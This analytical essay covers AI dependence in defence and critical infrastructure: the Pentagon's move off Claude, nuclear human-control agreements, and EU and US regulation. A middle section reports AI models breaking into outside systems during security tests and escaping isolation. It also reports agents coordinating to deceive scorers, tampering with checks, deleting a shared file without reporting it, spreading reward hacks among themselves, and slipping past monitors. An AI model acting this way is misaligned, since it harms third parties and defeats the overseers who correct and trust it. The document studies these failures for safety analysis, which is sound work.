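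The military took much longer. A defence official had told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a huge pain. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites CBS News reporting that Claude was still in use in the Iran campaign after Trump's order. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that the transition was about 90% complete and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that the military still used Claude for intelligence work, including for operations against Iran, until early October. Both accounts could be true if that work was in the remaining 10%.

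The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The report came 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Palantir had a strong interest in saying so, and the public has no independent measurement of whether analysts worked more slowly or missed more during the change.

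The department had several advantages that another organisation might lack. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks, Scientific American reports. By June the department was also testing models from Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with a handover.

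Once Anthropic had delivered a Claude model for the department's systems, it could not alter the model or shut it down, so the dispute could not interrupt the service. A hospital that uses a model over the internet, on computers the supplier controls, could lose access as soon as negotiations failed.

The case is a weaker test of whether officials would switch off an AI they feared. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant risk, yet his department kept using it in combat operations for months. Perhaps officials thought stopping at once would be more dangerous than continuing, which would fit the dependence argument. Or perhaps they didn't think Claude was very dangerous. The judge, Rita Lin, favoured the second explanation. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth's declaration, Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She also cited news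 reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, that spring.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case concerned adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Her order blocks the wider measures, including a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. The department may still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

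The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under a 2018 procurement law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

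Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable. They were right, but the models that replaced Claude are unpredictable too. Replacing Anthropic therefore did little about that problem, though it may have solved the department's problem of trust in a supplier.

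### Changing supplier and doing without AI

The department never tried to go back to working without AI. Michael said its mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it now uses several. Using several protects it against a dispute with one company but does not reduce its need for AI.

Changing AI suppliers is very different from doing without AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten analysts receive 10,000 satellite images a day. An AI picks out 1,000 that deserve attention, and each analyst examines 100. If the analysts change supplier, they need weeks or months of testing and then work much as before. Without AI, if each can skim 200 images a day, they cover only 2,000 and would need 40 more trained colleagues to cover the rest.

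These analysts could do nearly all their work with a second supplier's model, but only if the problem were limited to one company. If they came to suspect a flaw in frontier models generally, or if an enemy cut off the data centre that ran all of them, they would have to work by hand and could do only 20% of it.

The need for AI may well grow. Vincent quotes an official who makes staff learn to use AI by turning them away if they have not run their work through it at least once. Another official complained that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the AI tools were more limited. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests why few people would choose to go back to more limited tools.

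The department had used Claude for only about two years, so most of the people who did the work before 2024 were probably still available. After ten years of use, fewer will be. The US Navy faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. Its academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The Navy was able to revive the skill because somebody still knew how to teach it and because it was willing to spend classroom time on a method officers would rarely use.

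### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have also tried to agree in advance that AI will not make certain decisions. In the best example, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments' written accounts, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties. It is also narrow, because a leader who orders a launch after an AI wrongly reports an attack still has the control over the decision that the statement requires.

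The danger is greatest in early warning, because a leader might have about ten minutes to decide. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov could doubt it because he knew what the satellites had reported and how new the system was. An AI that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment might catch such an error, but if it did not, the officer would have less information for judging whether the warning was false.

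Even a very accurate warning system can mislead people about how likely an attack is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means about a 1% chance of a real attack. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in 1,000, the same alarm means about a 91% chance. A leader therefore needs to weigh the alarm together with the political situation, and automation bias makes it tempting to skip that step.

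The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers early warning and advice. But it is unclear which actions count as critical, and China did not join the promise.

### The agreement described after Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

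The public has only Bessent's wording to interpret, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Faisal takes "SI" to mean advanced AI, but Trump's executive order uses the term for all AI, so it is unclear which current systems the agreement would cover. "Involved" is a weak requirement, since an officer with ten seconds to veto an attack would meet it, and Bessent did not define "major". The table assumes that the agreement covers all military AI.

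| Use of AI | Statement of 2024 | Agreement as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| An AI tells a leader that missiles are coming | Not covered | Allowed if a human decides what to do |
| An AI recommends a nuclear response | Allowed if a human decides | Allowed if a human decides |
| An AI ranks targets for an air strike, and an officer approves them | Not covered | Allowed |
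| A drone's AI chooses and attacks a single truck | Not covered | Unclear, since a human should be "involved" but the attack may not be "major" |

The last row is close to what Anthropic and the Defense Department had fought over nine months earlier. The administration had refused to let a supplier forbid lethal autonomous warfare, then described an agreement with China against some of it. These positions are compatible, because the department's main complaint was that a company wanted to set the limit. An agreement between presidents leaves the decision with the government, which can also interpret "major" as it likes.

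### Why governments drew a line here

It is easier to agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions than to keep it from running power grids. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and very few people in each can order their use, so two leaders can settle most of the problem in one meeting. An agreement on power grids would have to bind thousands of companies. People also understand what a mistaken launch would mean without needing a theory about how AI might behave, whereas the harm from a grid company letting its operators' skills decline may not show for twenty years.

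There is also little commercial pressure to automate the decision to start a nuclear war, because doing so would not make a business more profitable or benefit its customers. Leaders give up nothing by promising to keep this decision for themselves, since they want to keep it anyway. That makes the promise easier to believe, which matters because neither country can inspect the other's software.

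Military pressure could still weaken it. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has reason to make retaliation more automatic. The Soviet Union built such a system in the 1980s, known in the West as "Dead Hand", though it apparently kept a human crew in a bunker to make the final decision. The pressure to automate is much stronger in conventional war, where drones and missiles leave seconds to react and a slow side loses. This probably explains why promises about conventional weapons are vaguer.

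Like a nuclear launch, some decisions in civilian infrastructure are rare and drastic. Governments could require a human to approve disconnecting a whole city from the grid, for example, at little cost to the grid's operator. Limiting the use of AI in the hourly work of balancing supply and demand is much harder, because using it there saves money every day.

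## How current AI models behave when given real authority

Ordinary software failures grounded flights in Britain in 2023 and caused the AWS outage in 2025. Frontier models have also caused harm in a different way, by pursuing a task too hard and using methods nobody had authorised. This is misalignment, the danger that would matter most with a superintelligent AI. Several developers disclosed serious cases in the summer of 2026. None of the models was superintelligent or in charge of infrastructure, but some acted for many hours without a human approving their actions.

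### Break-ins during security tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. Its fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

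Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model also broke into an outside system, but stopped when it realized its environment was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, could not, and then attacked third parties.

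The first three incidents came from six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot. Most runs presumably never reached the internet, so this rate is a poor guide to how models behave when they have the opportunity.

Other developers had similar trouble. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another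 company during testing, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system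 was real.

Anthropic concluded that its models had shown two forms of misalignment. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, pursuing the exercise even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore good evidence that present models may use methods nobody intended, but they provide very little evidence that the models have aims of their own.

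The circumstances were also unusual, because the testers had asked for a cyberattack and had removed the safeguards that come with the public versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the same combination of mistakes could happen in a control room. Suppose a grid company trains an AI agent on a simulator, and a technician connects the simulator to the live network by mistake. If staff at a substation called to ask why its breakers were opening, a careful human trainee would probably stop, but an agent that reasoned as Mythos 5 did might decide that the call was part of the simulation.

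### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

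The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the models that cheated least mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

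If an AI made 1,000 decisions a day in a control room and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat eight times a day, or about 2,900 times a year. This estimate is rough because Gray Swan counted whole tasks, which can take many steps, while a control room decision may be a single step. Gray Swan's scenarios also give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and most decisions about a power station's output probably don't. If one decision in 100 did, the AI would cheat once every 12 or 13 days. Many cheats would be harmless, such as marking a skipped routine check as done when the equipment was fine. But an agent that found a shortcut once might take it every day, and one that recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests might behave worse in real work.

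Someone would also have to notice the cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used another AI model to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

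Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. A grid company should therefore write clear rules for an agent and make the most dangerous actions impossible for it.

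AI agents also misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about four-fifths negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how common such behaviour is, because people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked.

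### Why a team of agents may check less

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, as Argonne's GridMind does for grid studies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

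The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents, rather than a single agent, built the program using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

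The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, less often discovered that it would harm patients, and, when they did discover this, less often tried to fix it. Each agent kept to the part it had been told to write, which is reasonable, but this left none of them looking after the whole program. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for about 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results much less well.

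Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did giving the agents a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. In a power grid's control room, one agent might forecast demand, another schedule power stations and a third plan repairs. All three could do their jobs properly and the grid could still have too little spare capacity, so one agent or, better, one person should be responsible for the total spare capacity.

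All the models in this study came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. The gap is also partly a matter of judgement, because the teams that missed more patients were saving money, as instructed. Still, few hospitals would want the balance between cost and lives to depend on how many agents wrote the software.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In at least some of the experiments, Vaid strongly nudged the agents towards cheating by telling them that any work passing the visible tests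 would be accepted. But the results suggest that catching one agent's shortcut is not enough if the others can still read about it. This is another route to common-mode failure, because agents that started out behaving well can pick up the same fault from a shared log.

### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its newer models would repeat the summer's behaviour. It built simulated versions of the incidents and recorded the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test, it gave models ordinary software tasks that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their test environment.

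| Model, oldest first | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows a large improvement. In the middle column, Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and the newest models did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading the rates as predictions because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that something about the situation was fake, so it is hard to tell from this test what they would do in a real control room that they mistook for a simulation.

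Mythos 5's behavior is partly the result of a commercial compromise. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It released the other version because staff found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, training on a wider set of them considerably reduced biased reasoning.

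Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to the incidents and to a separate one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. The company has since fixed or removed flawed training exercises, tightened the requirements for outside testers and introduced monitors that can stop a run in progress. These monitors reliably catch such behaviour in the company's own tests. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half.

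Progress is uneven at OpenAI too. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's ranking. But in September AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the older GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks.

### Why limited ability is a temporary protection

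In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined that claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples, withheld from the public, that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

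METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their instructions and behaved deceptively. None of these agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The agents still seemed far from able to keep a rogue copy of a model running against a determined effort to shut it down.

This is reassuring about the models METR examined, but less so about their successors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model attempts something catastrophic in one deployment in 100, and that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Then one deployment in a million ends in catastrophe. If a more capable model succeeds in one attempt in 100, the risk is 100 times higher, even though the model is no more inclined to misbehave. To offset that through training alone, developers would have to reduce attempts to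 one deployment in 10,000. Confirming that rate directly would take about 30,000 trials without an attempt, all realistic enough that the model did not treat them as tests. According to The Decoder, AISI has similarly warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models improve, even if they cheat no more often.

Models' abilities are improving quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a carefully secured simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing in July, failed all its attempts to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the public version should be harder to misuse, but a defence that relied on models lacking this ability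 would have lasted only a few months.

Authority can make up for a lack of ability, because a model that already runs a control room does not have to break into it. METR's judgement therefore does not apply when a company gives even a present-day agent autonomous control of its circuit breakers. A superintelligent AI would not be held back by limited ability, so people's safety would depend entirely on its aims and on safeguards it could not defeat.

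## Laws and standards for AI in critical infrastructure

Few laws yet limit how much control a company may give an AI over critical equipment. The European Union has written detailed rules, but they don't apply to infrastructure until December 2027. US officials have mostly written voluntary guidelines for AI in infrastructure. Some older rules that don't mention AI, such as reliability standards for power grids, are stricter.

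### Which infrastructure AI the EU calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. One high-risk category covers AI meant to serve as "safety components in the management and operation" of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure such as data centres, and supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water.

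An AI counts as a safety component if its developer intends it to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure could endanger them, whatever its intended purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second condition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. In July 2026 lawmakers narrowed the definition to exclude AI used only for matters such as efficiency or convenience. But such an AI still counts if its malfunction would endanger health and safety, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

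According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines also require that a government has designated the operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same AI would therefore fall outside this category at a company without that designation.

The Commission's examples on its AI Act Service Desk show how narrow the high-risk category is. It includes an AI that adjusts traffic lights and one that watches a grid for anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns, but not one that forecasts electricity demand. The Commission also leaves out an AI that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes. It accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the software and any harm.

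This approach makes sense for narrow software backed by independent safety equipment, but it doesn't account for how operators can come to rely completely on an AI that only gives forecasts.

The Act's explanatory text makes this problem worse. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". That fits a fire alarm, since a data centre can run without one. Taken literally, though, this description would exclude an AI that a power grid could no longer run without. The second route should prevent this absurd result, because the failure of such an AI would plainly endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

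### What the EU rules require

Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. Each has a limit that matters for infrastructure.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the AI's life | Covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce |
| Logging | Make the AI record events automatically and keep the records it controls for at least six months | Operators' skills may decline over many years |
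| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the AI's limits, override it and stop it | Applies "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Robustness | Make the AI as resilient as possible to faults, and resistant to attack | Backup plans are optional |

The limit on risk management probably excludes much of the danger of depending on AI. A developer can design a clearer display, but it can't stop a utility from dismissing the operators who know how to work without the AI.

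The company that uses the AI must assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. The company must also suspend the AI if it has reason to think normal use poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A six-hour blackout that hurt nobody and did no lasting damage might not count, even though it would be a useful warning.

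Developers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Commission can change this if self-assessment works badly. Public utilities don't have to study how an infrastructure AI would affect people's fundamental rights, though other public bodies must do so for most high-risk systems. The software that opens breakers might also decide which neighbourhoods lose power first, so this exemption may be less reasonable than it seems.

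### When the EU rules start, and who enforces them

The duties for infrastructure AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

An AI already on the market by the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the developer can also keep selling identical copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility could install an AI agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties until the design changed significantly. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so the exemption might not last long for an agent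 built on one. But it gives the utility a reason to delay an update that would make the agent safer.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office generally takes over when the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. But the European Parliament and Council left some areas to national authorities, apparently including critical infrastructure. If so, national authorities would supervise both an AI developer that sold a power-grid agent built on its own model and the utilities that used it.

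### Why aviation and medicine have their own laws

Aviation and medicine had demanding approval systems long before the EU's AI Act. If two authorities applied different tests to the same equipment, they could contradict each other. The EU avoided such conflicts differently in the two fields.

The EU's law on medical devices works much like the AI Act. It sets general requirements, and independent bodies check riskier products against them, so the EU applies the two laws together. A diagnostic AI is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside check, and the same body then examines it under both laws. The AI Act's duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028, and the Commission can remove those that duplicate device law.

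Aviation regulators write their own detailed technical rules, so only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to aircraft equipment. The regulators must take the Act's other requirements into account when they revise those rules. The Act's infrastructure category mentions road traffic but not air traffic, so a European version of the FAA's SMART system would fall mainly under aviation law. Military AI is exempt from the Act altogether.

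### Voluntary guidance in the United States

No US federal law written specifically for AI in infrastructure appears to bind private operators. NIST is preparing the profile on trustworthy AI for them that Sheh and Stanley announced in April 2026. The profile will suggest practices "to consider", so nobody will enforce it. NIST seems not to have published a full draft by early December.

The concept note sets a high technical standard. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to address the need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. They also list graceful degradation, where a system in trouble loses functions gradually, and fail-safe operation, where a system that breaks ends up in a safe condition. Frontier models are usually not deterministic, so a model given the same alarm log twice may propose two different plans. A utility could avoid this by letting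 the model choose only among switching sequences that engineers had already checked, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A utility can write NIST's recommendations into its contract with a supplier, and a court may ask whether a company that caused an accident had ignored them.

In December 2025, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies from six other countries published more specific advice, also voluntary, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI at all, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to make sure equipment can keep running when the AI fails. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during an outage.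 They also recommend against letting large language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

One of their technical recommendations is to prefer designs that send data out of the control system to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the system. An AI connected this way can still analyse a substation's measurements and advise its operators, but it cannot control the breakers, so the recommendation would rule out many agents.

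### State laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers. But when an AI wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the company using it must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's general AI framework or a similar standard. The company may write the policy after it starts using the AI, and a plan prepared under federal requirements meets the requirement.

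The original bill apparently also required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. Some accounts of the law still mention a shutdown requirement, but the final text does not include one. The act is in force, but it names no regulator to check the policies and sets no specific penalty for failing to write a policy.

California's SB 833, introduced in 2025, proposed much stricter human oversight. With some exceptions, a person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action before the AI carried it out. The bill did not become law that year. It would have covered only state agencies, such as the department that runs California's largest water supply system, not the private companies that supply most of the state's electricity.

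A separate California law from 2024 requires the state's emergency office to analyse threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure, but it places no limit on utilities. Similarly, New York's order requires utilities to list their uses of AI but does not limit how much authority they can give an AI.

### How California took Waymo off the freeways

Regulators have more power over a company that needs their permission to operate. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, *Fortune* reported.

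The ban inconvenienced the public very little. Passengers could take slower roads or find a human driver, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. In the earlier example of an AI that balances a grid, the fallback met 90% of demand, and switching the AI off became the better choice once suspicion reached 5%. For freeway travel, the fallback probably meets more than 99% of demand. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls below 0.5%, so a slight suspicion that the cars were dangerous was enough to justify California's ban.

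In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, the ban may have caused a few extra injuries by moving passengers to human drivers. But California could restrict the cars on one kind of road while the company fixed a particular fault, which is more precise than banning them completely.

The decision would be much harder in a city where most people had sold their cars and few young adults had learned to drive. The state would have the same legal power, but using it could keep nurses from reaching hospitals. Revocable permits, like those for Utah's prescribing pilots, are therefore most useful while a service is still small.

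### An AI agent for substations

Suppose a utility wants to reduce losses and restore power faster after faults by having an AI agent operate 200 high-voltage substations. The agent would open and close breakers without asking anyone. Laws and standards vary widely in how they would treat this proposal.

| Rule | Does it bind the utility? | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In the EU, from December 2027, if a government has designated the utility as critical | Risk management, logs, trained overseers and a way to stop the agent |
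| NIST profile | No | Considering fail-safe operation and graceful degradation |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | No | People responsible for safety decisions, and preferably no permanent connection from the AI to the breakers |
| Montana's act | In Montana | A reasonable written policy, possibly after the agent starts work |
| California's SB 833 | No | Human approval of most actions, had it passed and covered private utilities |
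| American grid reliability standards | Yes, for the high-voltage network | Certified operators, secure computers and a tested backup for the control centre |

In Europe, the second route should cover an agent meant to reduce losses, even if the utility argues that it is merely a tool for efficiency. If the agent closed the wrong breaker, it could send power down a line that a crew was repairing, which is the kind of danger that route covers.

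The utility might also take on the developer's duties. Under the Act, a company that adapts a general-purpose AI for a high-risk use becomes the provider, so a utility that connected a rented frontier model to its breakers would have to document and assess the whole system. The model's original developer would normally have to help, but it can avoid this by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility might then be unable to get the information it needs.

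In most of the United States, the utility would probably not need anyone's permission to use the AI. State regulators could ask questions when the utility tried to recover the cost from its customers, and the federal reliability standards would still apply. Under those standards, the utility is responsible for the result whether a person or an AI opens the breaker.

### Whether any rule requires a working fallback

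The EU AI Act requires a stop button or something similar that brings the AI to "a halt in a safe state". For the substation agent, that might mean leaving every breaker as it is. The grid would then be safe only until conditions changed, perhaps a few minutes on a stormy evening, and people would have to take over. The Act doesn't require the utility to employ enough people to take over or to have them practise. It only mentions that robustness measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

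Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated operators to plan how they will continue or restore their services after an incident. Since January 2025, a stricter rule has required financial firms to have sufficiently tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. This is unusually close to requiring a tested fallback, but a bank can comply with a plan to switch to another supplier's AI, so it may never find out whether its staff could manage without AI.

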